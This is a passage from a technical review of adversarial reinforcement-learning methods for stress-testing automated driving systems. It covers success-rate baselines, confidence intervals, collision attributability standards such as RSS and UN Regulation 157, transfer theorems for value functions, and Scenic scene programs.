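Generalising from few contexts remains difficult. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) uses a linear approximation around a training context to estimate what would happen in nearby contexts, then trains on those estimates. This helps where small changes have small effects. In the crosswalk scenario, the car reacts only once the pedestrian has left the kerb, so a difference of a few centimetres in position could make the approximation useless. *Before We Adapt* (2026) still calls zero-shot generalisation a bottleneck for agents that learn a model of their surroundings.

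### How hard were the starts?

A success rate should be compared with a lower and an upper reference point. For the lower one, the tester runs a naive adversary from the same starting positions, such as one that acts at random, keeps a constant speed or brakes hard. For the pedestrian who started 4 m back, continuing to walk was nearly enough to cause a failure, so a learned adversary's success from that start is no evidence of learning.

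From some starts, no adversary can cause a failure without breaking its rules, which limits how high an adversary's success rate can go. To estimate how many starts have a reachable failure, the tester runs a fresh search from each start or trains a new adversary there. The search must follow the same rules as the frozen adversary and have the same budget on training starts as on held-out starts. A start is counted if either this search or the frozen adversary finds a failure from it. The count is still only a lower bound, because both can miss the same failure.

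The crosswalk experiment already includes such a search, because the single-start recurrent networks succeeded from 30 of the 32 points. Between 30 and 32 points are therefore reachable, and the general network's 25 successes are between 78% and 83% of them. A reusable adversary is meant to avoid training from every start, but the tester needs to do so only once, on a sample, to find out how good the adversary is.

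Here is an invented example with 100 training starts and 100 held-out starts:

| | Training starts | Held-out starts |
|---|---|---|
| The frozen adversary causes a failure | 90 | 70 |
| A failure is reachable | 95 | 80 |
| Success rate | 90% | 70% |
| 95% interval for the success rate | 83% to 94% | 60% to 78% |
| Share of reachable failures | 94.7% | 87.5% |

The raw gap is 20 points. It falls to about 7 points when results are measured as a share of reachable failures, because the held-out group contains more starts from which nobody found a failure.

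The intervals in the table are Wilson intervals. For an observed rate $\hat p$ over $n$ starts, the limits are

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95%. Unlike the simpler textbook interval, they never go above 100% or below zero. Combining the limits for the two groups gives an interval of about 9 to 31 points for the raw gap. For the gap in reachable failures it is about −1 to 17 points, even if we treat the counts of reachable starts as exact. So a test of this size shows that the adversary succeeds less often from the held-out starts, but it can't rule out that harder starts are the whole explanation.

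Excluding the starts where the naive adversary succeeds can change the result again. Suppose a car that just brakes hard causes a failure from 10 of the training starts and 40 of the held-out ones, and the learned adversary succeeds from all of those too. Among the remaining reachable starts, where causing a failure takes some skill, the learned adversary succeeds from 80 of 85 in training (94%) and 30 of 40 held out (75%), so the gap is back up to 19 points. The held-out group had more impossible starts but also many more easy ones, so correcting for only one of these would have been misleading.

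With 20 starts instead of 100, the estimated success rate is much less precise. A result of 14 out of 20 is also 70%, but its interval runs from 48% to 85%. Repeating each start ten times doesn't help much, because the repeats measure the simulator's randomness, not the variation between starts.

These intervals all describe a single trained adversary, and training again with another seed can produce a better or worse one. In another invented example, five adversaries succeed from 70, 48, 81, 66 and 75 of the same 100 held-out starts. Pooling the 500 runs gives a success rate of 68%, with an interval of 64% to 72%. Treating the five adversaries as a sample of what the training method produces gives an interval of roughly 52% to 84% for the method's average. Both calculations are correct, but the narrower interval assumes 500 independent results when only five adversaries were trained. The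 simplest solution is to publish all five numbers.

### Which collisions count

Changing where a vehicle starts can also make a crash unavoidable. If the lead car starts close enough and then brakes hard, no driver behind it could stop in time, and the adversary's success rate rises without revealing a fault in the driving system. A collision is *avoidable* if some sequence of steering and braking would have prevented it. It is *attributable* if a careful and competent driver would have avoided it. The second condition is stricter because a machine with instant reactions can avoid collisions that no person could.

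A search for the most likely failure can easily find the same kind of failure repeatedly. In their 2019 paper on changing the reward, Corso and colleagues simulated two cars approaching a crosswalk with a pedestrian on each side, and had the search return 25 failures. A failure meant that a car came within half a metre of a pedestrian or the other car. Under the ordinary reward of adaptive stress testing, the lead car stopped well before the crosswalk in all 25 failures, and a pedestrian then came too close to it. The success rate would be 25 out of 25, even though the search found only one kind of failure, which the car could do nothing about.

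They tried two changes, in separate experiments. To get more variety, they gave the adversary a bonus for failures in which the paths differed from those it had already found. Of the 25 failures the search then returned, 15 were still caused by a pedestrian, but the other ten now pointed to possible faults in the cars. In four of those, the lead car braked too little, and in six, the second car came too close to the first.

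To get failures for which the car was to blame, they used *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), a set of driving rules under which no collisions would happen if everybody followed them. For a car at speed $v_r$ behind another at speed $v_f$, the safe distance is

$$d = \left[v_r\rho + \tfrac12 a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right]_+,$$

where $\rho$ is the response time, $a$ the greatest acceleration during that time, $b_{\min}$ the braking that the rules demand of the rear car and $b_{\max}$ the hardest braking of the front car. The sign $[\,\cdot\,]_+$ replaces a negative result by zero. Once the distance is too short, both lengthwise and sideways, the rules require a proper response, such as braking. Corso and colleagues counted a failure only if the car had responded improperly for more than a set share of the run.

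The test used one car and one pedestrian, with 1,000 action sequences sampled from each trained adversary. With the ordinary reward, the car was not at fault in the most common type of collision. With the RSS reward, the car had behaved improperly at some point in every collision, and in most of them for more than a quarter of the time steps. In the collision described in detail, though, the car failed to stop because of sensor noise, which the adversary controls, so a careful driver with equally bad information might also have hit the pedestrian.

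The verdict also depends on the response time. Corso and colleagues set it to zero because their simulated car had no delay, and they warn that industrial users should choose such values with care. With their other values (acceleration of 0.1 $g$ and braking of 0.7 $g$), the safe distance between two cars at 12 m/s is zero. A response time of one second raises it to about 14.3 m. In the cruise-control example, the cars have about 15.5 m of clear road between them if they start 20 m apart, and 10.5 m if they start 15 m apart. With a one-second response time, moving one car 5 m closer therefore turns a safe start into a dangerous one.

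Rules on the adversary, such as limits on its speed or acceleration, exclude absurd behaviour. But *From Attacks to Curricula* points out that a trajectory can be reasonable for the other car and still leave the driving system no way to avoid a collision. The tester therefore also needs to check, by one of several methods, whether each collision was avoidable.

Ruan and colleagues use speeds, distances and the limits of braking and steering to calculate whether a car that reacts instantly could still escape. The calculation doesn't depend on any particular driving software, which they see as its main advantage over checks tied to one controller. It is very lenient towards the adversary, since no real driver reacts instantly.

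*From Attacks to Curricula* instead has an expert program drive through each scenario. A scenario passes if the expert avoids a collision and completes at least 85% of its route. After the researchers retrained their scenario generator, the number of scenarios that failed this check fell from 606 to 20, and the pass rate rose from 96.05% to 99.87%. The expert knows in advance where the other cars will go, so a pass shows that the scenario can be driven safely, but not that a driver without this knowledge would manage it. A better driver might also succeed in some of the scenarios the expert fails.

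A third approach designs the adversary so that its collisions can be avoided. *SaFeR* (Cui, Liang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a model of ordinary traffic trained on recorded driving. At each step, the model ranks 3,969 combinations of acceleration and turning rate by how likely a human driver would be to choose them. The adversary may use only the top 20, and it picks the one that brings it closest to the system under test, unless that would make a collision unavoidable.

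To judge this, Cui and colleagues estimate the *largest feasible region*, the set of situations from which the best possible driver could still escape. The value of a situation $s$ is

$$V^*(s) = \min_{\pi}\,\max_{t}\, h(s_t),$$

where $h$ is −1 while the two cars are more than 0.3 m apart and 16 when they are closer. The maximum picks out the worst moment of a run, and the minimum picks the driving policy for which that moment is least bad. If the value is zero or less, an escape exists. Nobody can try every policy, so a neural network estimates the value from 300,000 recorded interactions.

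The method's evaluation had two stages and used 1,000 scenes from each of two collections of recorded traffic, Waymo's and nuPlan. In the first stage, the car under attack replayed its recorded path without reacting. The collision rate is the share of these scenes that ended in a crash. In the second stage, a planner that could react drove the same car. The solution rate is the share of scenes the planner handled safely.

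| Method and data | Collision rate | Solution rate |
|---|---|---|
| SaFeR, Waymo | 76.1% | 86.5% |
| SaFeR without the feasibility constraint, Waymo | 82.7% | 52.7% |
| ADV-BMT, a rival method, Waymo | 91.5% | 32.4% |
| SaFeR, nuPlan | 75.7% | 80.1% |

Removing the constraint raised the collision rate by less than 7 percentage points and lowered the solution rate by nearly 34. A high solution rate alone would prove little, since a planner also handles harmless scenes safely, but the two rates together limit the share of scenes that could be both dangerous to the replayed car and solvable for the planner. On the Waymo scenes, that share was at least 62.6%. For ADV-BMT, the rival with the highest collision rate, it was at most 32.4%, which makes ADV-BMT clearly the worse test by this measure.

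The car replays a recording here and cannot brake, so the collision rate does not measure success in the same sense as the earlier tables. When the planner could react, it solved most of SaFeR's scenes. However, the same planner supplied part of the data from which the network learned what is avoidable, so this solution rate may overstate how well the method works. Testing with a different planner would be more independent.

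The nuPlan row is the closest these results come to a test on new starting positions, because the traffic model had trained only on Waymo data. The collision rate hardly changed, but the solution rate fell by more than 6 points, so measuring only collisions would have made the transfer look almost perfect.

Regulators need a standard that doesn't depend on one laboratory's planner. UN Regulation 157 (2021) covers automated lane keeping on motorways. Where no specific rule applies, its text, as reproduced by Lexploria, requires the system to perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver" could. The specific rule for a car that cuts in applies only if that car keeps a steady speed below the automated car's and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. An adversary that brakes as it swerves doesn't keep a steady speed, so the general standard applies.

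The European Commission's *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* describes two computer models of a driver, which the regulation supplies to separate preventable situations from the rest in three types of motorway event. A tester can replace the driving system with one of these models, run it from the same start, and call the collision attributable to the system if the model avoids it. But it isn't settled how well the models measure human skill. When tested on 38 real near-crashes in which a car cut in, they behaved rather differently from the human drivers, and one model generally braked later.

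The regulation's scope is also narrow. A UN forum has since approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving (Global Issues, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The rules take effect in January 2027 (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). An adversary that attacks at a crosswalk or a junction needs a reference driver for those places as well.

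Any reference driver must take over early enough to be able to prevent the crash. Ruan and colleagues leave out the last 0.8 seconds before each crash when they count infeasible moments, because by then nothing can prevent it. If the reference driver took over at that point, every collision would look unavoidable. Running it from the original starting configuration avoids this problem, and also means that a crash caused by the driving system following too closely counts as that system's failure.

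The tester must then decide whether the adversary repeats its recorded moves in the rerun or reacts to the reference driver. If it repeats them, the reference driver may escape only because it is somewhere else when the attack comes. If it reacts, the reference driver faces a new attack, and the rerun tests whether a careful driver could survive this adversary from this start. Letting the adversary react is the more natural test for a frozen policy, because both drivers then face the same opponent. The published success rate and the fresh search that sets the ceiling should then both be limited to attributable collisions.

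## When a failure found from one start carries over to another

Each run of the cruise-control test took Qin and colleagues about half a minute, so running a frozen adversary from 100,000 starts would take more than a month. They proposed a shortcut that uses an estimate of the value function, which training the adversary already produces. Looking up a start's estimated value takes almost no time. Their theorems imply that if the system under test fails from one start, it also fails from other starts with nearly the same value.

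### The reward

The theorems depend on the exact form of the reward at the last step, $T$, which is the only one that can differ from zero:

$$R_T = \begin{cases} \rho(\neg\psi, s) & \text{if it kept all its rules,} \\ -M\,|\rho_{\min}| & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $s$ is the whole run and $\rho(\neg\psi, s)$ is the robustness value of the *violation*, which Qin and colleagues limit to the range from $\rho_{\min}$ to $-\rho_{\min}$. $M$ counts the rules that rank at or below the most important rule the adversary broke, including any it obeyed. They write the penalty as $-M\rho_{\min}$, which would be a bonus because $\rho_{\min}$ is negative. The absolute value gives the penalty their explanation describes.

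Suppose an adversary must not run a red light, reverse or speed, in that order of importance, and the robustness value can range from −5 to 5. The penalty is then 5 points for speeding, 10 for reversing and 15 for running a red light. An adversary that breaks several rules gets only the penalty for the most important one. A run within the rules never scores below −5, so the adversary gains nothing by breaking them. A positive score always means that the run is a counterexample.

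### The theorem for exact values

Let $V^*$ be the value function of the best possible adversary, in a simulator without randomness. Suppose this adversary has found a counterexample from the start $x_0$, with robustness $\tau > 0$. Let $x_0'$ be a new start with

$$|V^*(x_0) - V^*(x_0')| < \delta, \qquad \delta < \gamma^T|\rho_{\min}|.$$

Then the adversary also keeps its rules from $x_0'$, and the violation there has a robustness of at least $\tau - \delta/\gamma^T$.

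The proof is short. Only the last reward can differ from zero, so $V^*(x_0) = \gamma^T\tau$. If the adversary broke a rule from the new start, the value there would be $-\gamma^T M|\rho_{\min}|$ with $M$ at least 1. The two values would then differ by

$$\gamma^T(\tau + M|\rho_{\min}|) > \gamma^T|\rho_{\min}| > \delta,$$

which contradicts the assumption. So the adversary keeps its rules, and $V^*(x_0') = \gamma^T\rho'$, where $\rho'$ is the robustness of the new violation. Dividing $|\gamma^T\tau - \gamma^T\rho'| < \delta$ by $\gamma^T$ gives the result.

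The new run is guaranteed to be a counterexample if the difference in value, $\delta$, is at most $\gamma^T\tau$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $T = 20$ steps, $\gamma^T$ is about 0.818, so for a violation of $\tau = 0.4$ m, as in run B of the earlier example, $\delta$ can be up to about 0.33.

The theorem is weaker than it looks, because with this reward the value of a start is its discounted outcome. Dividing the exact value $V^*(x_0')$ by $\gamma^T$ gives the robustness of the new violation, without any information about $x_0$. The proof also works only if both runs last the same number of steps, because discounting lowers the value of a later violation.

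### The theorem for approximate values

In practice the tester has only an estimate, $V_k$, from $k$ rounds of training. The second theorem assumes that this estimate is within $\alpha$ of $V^*$ at every state, and that the estimated values of the two starts differ by at most $\beta$. The robustness of the new violation is then at least

$$\tau - \frac{2\alpha + \beta}{\gamma^T}.$$

To prove it, Qin and colleagues go from one true value to the other by way of the two estimates:

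$$|V^*(x_0) - V^*(x_0')| \le \underbrace{|V^*(x_0) - V_k(x_0)|}_{\le\,\alpha} + \underbrace{|V_k(x_0) - V_k(x_0')|}_{\le\,\beta} + \underbrace{|V_k(x_0') - V^*(x_0')|}_{\le\,\alpha}.$$

They then apply the first theorem with $\delta = 2\alpha + \beta$.

This last step has a gap because the first theorem describes the best possible adversary, while the tester's adversary follows an imperfect estimate. The inequality shows that a counterexample exists from the new start, but not that the trained adversary will produce it.

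Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, worked out how much an imperfect estimate can cost. They considered a *greedy* policy, which always takes the action that looks best according to the estimate. If the estimate is within $\alpha$ of $V^*$ everywhere, the greedy policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$V^*(x) - V_\pi(x) \le \frac{2\gamma\alpha}{1-\gamma}.$$

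At a single step, the estimate can undervalue the better action by $\gamma\alpha$ and overvalue the worse one by the same amount, so a wrong choice can reduce the value by up to $2\gamma\alpha$. The same mistake can happen at every later step, and the discounted sum of these losses gives the bound. For $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor in front of $\alpha$ is 198, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also calculates.

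In a run of 20 steps, the sum has only 20 terms, which reduces the factor to about 36. A guarantee for the trained adversary would therefore need roughly $38\alpha$ in place of the theorem's $2\alpha$. For the violation of 0.4 m and two starts with equal estimates, the error in the value function would have to be below 0.009, compared with 0.16 under the published formula.

This is a worst case, in which every error points in the most harmful direction. *Taming "data-hungry" reinforcement learning?* (2024) gives a much better bound for problems where small errors don't grow over the run. The loss is then at most proportional to the *square* of the Bellman error, which is the mismatch between a state's estimated value and the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. Reducing that error tenfold therefore reduces the bound a hundredfold. But the result only applies close to the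 optimum, and it covers continuous actions, so it doesn't fit an adversary that picks one of three accelerations.

A simpler way to close the gap is to replace $V^*$ with the trained adversary's own value function, $V_\pi$. The value of each start is then the discounted outcome of the run this adversary produces there. The same three-part inequality gives the same bound, without any extra loss for wrong choices. However, $\alpha$ becomes the error in predicting this adversary's results, which the tester can measure by running the adversary from some starts and comparing the outcomes with the predictions.

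### The cruise-control results

Qin and colleagues tested the second theorem on the cruise control, with $\gamma = 0.99$ and $T = 20$. They took a start that had produced a counterexample, sampled others whose estimated values were within $\beta$ of its estimated value, and ran the frozen adversary from each one.

| Largest difference in value, $\beta$ | Lower bound on robustness | Mean robustness | Starts | Counterexamples |
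|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.034 | 0.129 | 1,225 | 1,192 (97.3%) |
| 0.2 | −0.089 | 0.100 | 1,633 | 1,565 (95.8%) |
| 0.5 | −0.455 | 0.048 | 1,883 | 1,565 (83.1%) |
| 1 | −1.067 | −0.293 | 3,159 | 1,565 (49.5%) |
| 2 | −2.289 | −0.401 | 3,571 | 1,565 (43.8%) |

The bound guarantees a counterexample only in the first row. At $\beta = 0.2$ it is already negative, so it would hold even if every new run ended safely, yet 95.8% of them were counterexamples.

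In the first row it works slightly worse. Under the theorem, every run should have a robustness of at least 0.034, so all 1,225 should be counterexamples, but 33 were not. Qin and colleagues point out that the mean robustness is above the bound in every row, but the theorem applies to each run, not just the average, so at least one of its assumptions must have failed.

The most likely cause is $\alpha$. They report neither $\alpha$ nor $\tau$, but every row of the table fits $\tau - 2\alpha/\gamma^T \approx 0.156$. A violation that ends in contact has a robustness of about 0.16, the small margin that the requirement adds to a car's length. This suggests that $\tau$ was about 0.156 and that they set $\alpha$ to zero, as if the value function were exact. An error of only 0.014 would reduce the bound in the first row to zero.

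The paper lists a "standard deviation" of 0.0064 for the first row, which can't be right. With that standard deviation and a mean of 0.129, at most three of the 1,225 runs could have fallen to zero or below, but there were 33 misses. If 0.0064 is the variance, the standard deviation is 0.08, and 33 misses are unsurprising.

Widening the range from 0.2 to 2 added 1,938 starts, and the driving system met its requirement in all of them. The number of counterexamples therefore stayed at 1,565, and their share of starts fell from 95.8% to 43.8% only because there were more starts. Sampling more starts with distant values would have lowered the share further, so the 43.8% doesn't measure how well the adversary generalises.

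Subtracting each row from the next gives the results for each band, assuming each sample contains the one before it, as the constant count of 1,565 suggests. If the estimates are accurate and the new starts have lower values than the known one, the expected robustness is the difference in value divided by $\gamma^T$.

| Difference in value | Starts | Counterexamples | Expected robustness | Mean robustness |
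|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 | 1,225 | 1,192 | 0.03 or more | 0.13 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 408 | 373 | −0.09 to 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 250 | 0 | −0.46 to −0.09 | −0.29 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 1,276 | 0 | −1.07 to −0.46 | −0.80 |
| 1 to 2 | 412 | 0 | −2.29 to −1.07 | −1.23 |

Every average lies in the expected range, so the value function predicted this adversary's average results well. It also explains the sharp cutoff. A start with a counterexample should have a value between zero and about 0.13, since contact limits the violation to 0.16 m. All such starts lie within about 0.13 of the known one, and this adversary should find no failures from starts much farther away.

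Using an estimated-value cutoff of 0.2 to choose which starts to simulate would have found all 1,565 counterexamples, with 68 wasted runs. A cutoff of 0.1 would have found 76% of them, with 33 wasted runs. A tester has to choose the cutoff before seeing these results, and zero is the natural choice because it separates predicted violations from predicted safe runs.

Most of these starts were probably new to the adversary. Training a deep Q-network on this test took 1.93 hours on average, or about 235 runs at half a minute each. If the adversary in the table had similar training, it could have trained from only a small fraction of the 3,571 starts. But training drew starts from the whole range, so the new starts test interpolation.

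Qin and colleagues did not train a fresh adversary on any of the 1,938 safe starts, so a low value there may reflect the adversary's limits as much as the cruise control's safety.

### Starts that are close on the road

The theorems don't cover starts that are merely close in position, so an engineer who has found a crash at 15 m can't use them to infer what happens at 14 m or 16 m. Two almost identical starts can have very different values, and a short gap at low speed can have the same value as a long gap at high speed.

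The failures that Qin and colleagues found around the 15 m start differed in lead-car speed as well as distance. They also found several failing starts whose values differed by no more than 0.0000065. Other starts failed even though no start with a similar value did, which is harder to explain. This would be impossible if the values were exact and the difference between them were small enough, and Qin and colleagues suggest that training had not come close enough to the optimum.

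The difference of 0.0000065 in value is not as small as it looks. They mention that values were small in this test because the runs were long. In a run of 1,000 steps with $\gamma = 0.99$, $\gamma^T$ is about 0.000043, so the same difference in value corresponds to 0.15 m of robustness, almost all of the 0.16 m between the safe distance and contact. Singh and Yee warn more generally that, with heavy discounting, a policy that reaches its goal can have nearly the same value as one that never does.

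Closeness in position does imply closeness in value if everything changes smoothly. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) gives one such condition for rewards that vary smoothly:

$$\gamma\,(L_P^s + L_\pi L_P^a) < 1.$$

$L_P^s$ and $L_P^a$ limit how much the next state can change when the current state or the action, respectively, changes a little, and $L_\pi$ limits how much the policy's action can change with the state. When the condition holds, the values of two starts differ by at most a constant times the distance between the starts.

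The cruise-control adversary can't meet this condition if it reacts to the other car at all. It chooses from three accelerations, and after training it always makes the same choice in the same state. *Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning* (2021) proves that a continuous policy of this kind must choose the same action everywhere. So a policy that reacts must switch abruptly somewhere, perhaps braking when the cars are 12.00 m apart and accelerating at 12.01 m. If two starts fall on either side of the switch, the lead car's actions already differ at the first step.

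The best possible adversary switches actions only where both choices lead to equally good results, so its value doesn't jump there. A trained adversary may switch in the wrong place, which can make its value jump. The driving system can also cause jumps, for example if it changes from cruising to hard braking at a fixed distance. The adversary's rules can too, because slowing to exactly the minimum speed counts as a violation and brings the full penalty.

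Even without jumps, small differences can grow. If the difference between two runs can grow by 10% per step, runs that start 10 cm apart can be 67 cm apart after 20 steps. For runs without a time limit, *On the continuity and smoothness of the value function in reinforcement learning* (2024) derives how the guarantee weakens. With 10% growth per step and a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, halving the distance between two starts lowers the bound on their difference in value by only about 7%.

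Differences can also shrink. A cruise control closes a gap that is too wide, so a car that begins 1 m farther back may soon be in almost the same place. This helps a replay of recorded actions, such as the one Humeniuk and colleagues used to search for new starts. According to a lemma that Qin and colleagues take from earlier work, the violation still occurs if every quantity in the requirement stays within $\tau$ of its original course. For a violation of 0.16 m, the distance between the cars would have to stay within 0.16 m of the original throughout the run. A policy that reacts can succeed from starts far outside this range, because it doesn't have to reproduce the same crash.

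### How accurate the value function is

The second theorem needs a limit on the error that holds at every state, and most training methods don't supply one. Q-learning with a table approaches the exact values eventually, but that gives no figure for the error after a few hundred runs. A method called value iteration does give one. It updates the estimate for every state in turn, and Qin and colleagues cite a result that the estimate is within $\alpha$ once two successive rounds differ by at most

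$$\frac{\alpha(1-\gamma)}{2\gamma}.$$

For $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, this is about 0.00005. They add that value iteration is impractical for large problems and that deep Q-learning may not converge.

Training reduces the Bellman error, which can be small even when the values are badly wrong. Suppose a network overestimates the value of every state before the end of the run by 0.1. Because the estimates for neighbouring steps are wrong by the same amount, the Bellman error between them is only 0.001, and the full 0.1 appears only at the last step. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (2022) proves the stronger result that one estimate can have a lower Bellman error than another everywhere without being closer to the true value anywhere.

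Singh and Yee show that the error in the values is at most the largest Bellman error divided by $1 - \gamma$. To use this bound, the tester would need the largest Bellman error over all states, but a network's training loss is an average over the states visited in training. With $\gamma = 0.99$, even a Bellman error of at most 0.001 in every state would only guarantee values within 0.1 of the correct ones.

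The cruise-control adversary also doesn't observe how much time is left or the smallest distance between the cars so far, though both affect its reward. Two cars 10 m apart may be certain to crash with 15 steps left but unable to crash with only one. Once the cars have been 4.6 m apart, the requirement stays broken whatever they do next. The adversary observes only the current distance and the two speeds, so its value function must assign the same value to situations with different outcomes.

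*Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2016) shows that ordinary Q-learning doesn't directly apply to such rewards for this reason. The start of a run is unambiguous because no time has passed, but Q-learning calculates its value from the values of later states. For the cruise-control requirement, the problem would go away if the adversary's inputs also included the remaining time and the smallest distance so far.

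A tester who can't prove a limit on the error can estimate one by sampling. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, did this for neural networks that learn which states lead to danger within a given time. Their two methods compare a network's predictions with sampled results and give a guarantee that holds with a stated probability. Both can also tolerate a few large errors in exchange for a weaker guarantee, and they prove that the two methods are equivalent.

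The simplest version for an adversary would be to run it from 300 random starts and record the largest difference between the predicted and actual discounted outcomes. The tester could then be 95% confident that at most 1% of starts have a larger difference, because if more than 1% did, the chance of missing them all would be below $0.99^{300}$, or 4.9%. The 300 runs would take two and a half hours at half a minute each. The guarantee holds only for starts from the same distribution, so it wouldn't cover a wider range of distances.

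### The chase on a grid

Qin and colleagues measured transfer in more detail in the chase game, where a capture counts as a failure. They used PPO to train a pursuer on a four-by-four grid against an evader that moves two cells at a time. The pursuer succeeded from 163 of the 240 possible starts (67.9%), while random pursuers succeeded from about 10%. Since training used all 240 starts, the 67.9% is a training success rate.

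They then moved the same pursuer to other grids.

| Grid | Possible starts | Trained pursuer | Random pursuer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 12 | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| 4 × 4 (training) | 240 | 67.9% | 2.9% |
| 5 × 5 | 600 | 70.3% | 1.0% |
| 10 × 10 | 9,900 | 9.3% | 0.3% |

The random pursuer's 2.9% on the training grid comes from a single attempt per start, while the 10% is an average over ten random pursuers. The baseline therefore varies a lot, and the ratio of 28 to 1 on the largest grid is only a rough guide.

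The pursuer did succeed from some starts it had never trained on. It succeeded from 917 starts on the ten-by-ten grid. Even if it recognised a four-by-four corner of that grid, only 240 starts would lie inside that corner, so at least 677 successes came from new positions. Still, it failed from more than 90% of the starts. The longer distances may explain some of these failures, because each game has a time limit, but the paper doesn't give the limit or the number of starts from which a capture was possible.

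A second experiment tested values as a predictor. A new pursuer trained on the ten-by-ten grid from 100 random starts, against an evader that moves one cell at a time. Qin and colleagues count 4,950 possible starts here, which treats each pair of cells as one start regardless of who stands where. They picked five starts with known counterexamples and looked for all the starts with similar estimated values. For four of the five, the difference in value met the condition of the first theorem, and they report the average for those four:

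| Difference in value below | Share that were also counterexamples |
|---|---|
| 1 | 97.35% |
| 0.5 | 97.42% |
| 0.1 | 98.83% |
| 0.01 | 100% |

The percentages apply only to starts whose values are close to that of a known failure, and the paper doesn't say how many there were. If 300 starts qualified, the results don't cover the other 4,650. The selection may also include some of the 100 training starts. The 97% is therefore not a success rate from new starts after training on 2% of them. Measuring that rate would have required running the pursuer from all 4,850 starts it hadn't trained on.

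### Lane changes and a yellow light

Qin and colleagues also trained an adversary to cut in front of another car on a two-lane motorway. The driving system predicts the sideways distance a short time ahead, cruises while that distance is safe and brakes hard when it isn't. The adversary starts in the left lane and has to be in front when it merges, since otherwise it could drive into the other car's side. After 106 training runs, 71% of runs ended in a collision, and after 371, about 76% did.

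The researchers began with one failing start, in which both cars had a speed of 12 and were 16 m apart. They then found several other failing starts with similar speeds and distances that had not come up in training. This is direct evidence that failures transfer to new starts. But the researchers don't report how many starts they tried, so the success rate is unknown, and the collision rates of 71% and 76% are from training.

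In another test, the adversary leads the other car towards a yellow light, which turns red after two seconds. The adversary must not speed, reverse or run the red light. It learned to get through the junction on yellow with the other car following at a suitable distance. The other car then braked too late and ended up in the junction on red. After 247 training runs, the success rate was 64%. The adversary always began 30 m from the light. Qin and colleagues report no test from new starts.

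### A small change to the driving system

Their last theorem keeps the start the same and changes the driving system, for example through a software update. It uses an *approximate bisimulation*, a way of pairing the states of two systems so that paired states differ by at most $\epsilon$. Whatever action the adversary takes from paired states, the two systems must be able to move to states that are also paired. If $\epsilon$ is smaller than $\tau$, the old counterexample is still a counterexample for the new system, because no quantity in the requirement can change enough to undo the violation. For the cruise control, an update would have to keep the distance within about 16 cm of its old value at every step.

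On the four-by-four grid, the trained pursuer did just as well when the evader moved one cell at a time instead of two, and succeeded from 72.5% of starts when the evader moved three or four. Qin and colleagues then trained a pursuer from 200 random starts on the ten-by-ten grid and divided each cell into smaller ones. The evader used the finer grid, while the pursuer still chose its moves by the original cells. From three sets of 300 random starts, the pursuer succeeded 89% of the time with cells divided three by three, and 78% with cells divided five by five.

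These two figures are better estimates of the success rate on held-out starts than the earlier experiment's 97% to 100%, because the starts were random and didn't have to resemble a known failure. The 200 training starts were about 4% of the 4,950 on the original grid, so most of the tested starts were probably new. But there is no random pursuer to compare against, and the finer grid may have made the evader easier or harder to catch.

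## Highway adversaries and moved vehicles

A motorway with several cars allows many more starting arrangements than a small grid or a single lane with two cars. *Interpretable Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, 2026) trains an adversary with SAC in such traffic and reports that it can generalise to unseen traffic configurations when a program shifts the vehicles' initial positions. The other cars use adaptive cruise control and change lanes by the MOBIL rule, so they can react in more ways than cars under the cruise control used by Qin and colleagues.

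The claim is one sentence in a two-page abstract. Chang gives no success rate, does not say how far the cars moved, and does not mention any starting positions held out of training. Chang also does not make clear whether the adversary was trained on one arrangement and then tested with the cars moved, or whether the cars were moved during training so that it would learn to handle new arrangements. In the second case, the test may have covered only starting positions within the range used in training.

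### Describing starts with Scenic

Chang placed the cars with Scenic, a programming language for traffic scenes. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Scenic*, designed it so that a program defines a probability distribution over scenes, from which each simulation takes a fresh draw. In the current version of Scenic, a program for the cruise-control test could look like this:

```
model scenic.domains.driving.model

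gap = Range(10, 20)
ego = new Car
lead = new Car ahead of ego by gap
require gap < 14 or gap > 16
```

The `Range` line draws the gap uniformly between 10 m and 20 m. Unless the programmer specifies otherwise, Scenic puts a car at a random point on a road, facing in the direction of traffic. The last line discards every draw between 14 m and 16 m, so an adversary trained with this program never starts at those distances. To test the frozen adversary on the missing distances, the tester replaces the last line with `require 14 <= gap <= 16`. Two programs this short would have been enough to document the training and held-out starts in Chang's experiment.

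Scenic can also shift cars that already have a position. The statement `mutate lead` adds normally distributed noise to the car's position and heading, as Scenic's *Statements Reference* explains, and the programmer can scale the noise. With a standard deviation of 1 m, about 95% of cars would move less than 2 m along the road. The default noise doesn't change the speeds or the number of cars. Finding failures after shifts of this size is a much weaker result than finding them with gaps anywhere from 10 m to 80 m, and Chang's claim is compatible with either.

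A Scenic program can describe behaviour as well as positions. A scripted car might wait until another car is within 15 m and then brake, and the programmer can randomize both the distance and the braking strength. A search method such as the *cross-entropy method* can then look for values that cause a crash. It samples a batch of values, simulates the scenario with each, shifts the distribution towards those that came closest to a failure, and repeats. Fremont and colleagues make this search available through VerifAI, a toolkit for falsification. The search can only adjust the script that a programmer has written, whereas a learned adversary chooses its own acceleration and steering at every step.

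### A platoon and a multi-lane motorway

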